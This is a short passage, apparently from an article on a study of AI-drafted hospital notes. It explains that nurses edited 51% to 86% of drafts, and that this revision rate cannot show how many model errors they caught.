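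Nurses are the safeguard for those sections. They changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, month and shift, so they were not just approving the model's text. But the researchers did not sort the edits by type or examine the reasons for them. Some edits may have corrected hallucinations, while others may have added missing details or adjusted the wording, so the revision rate does not measure how many errors the nurses caught.
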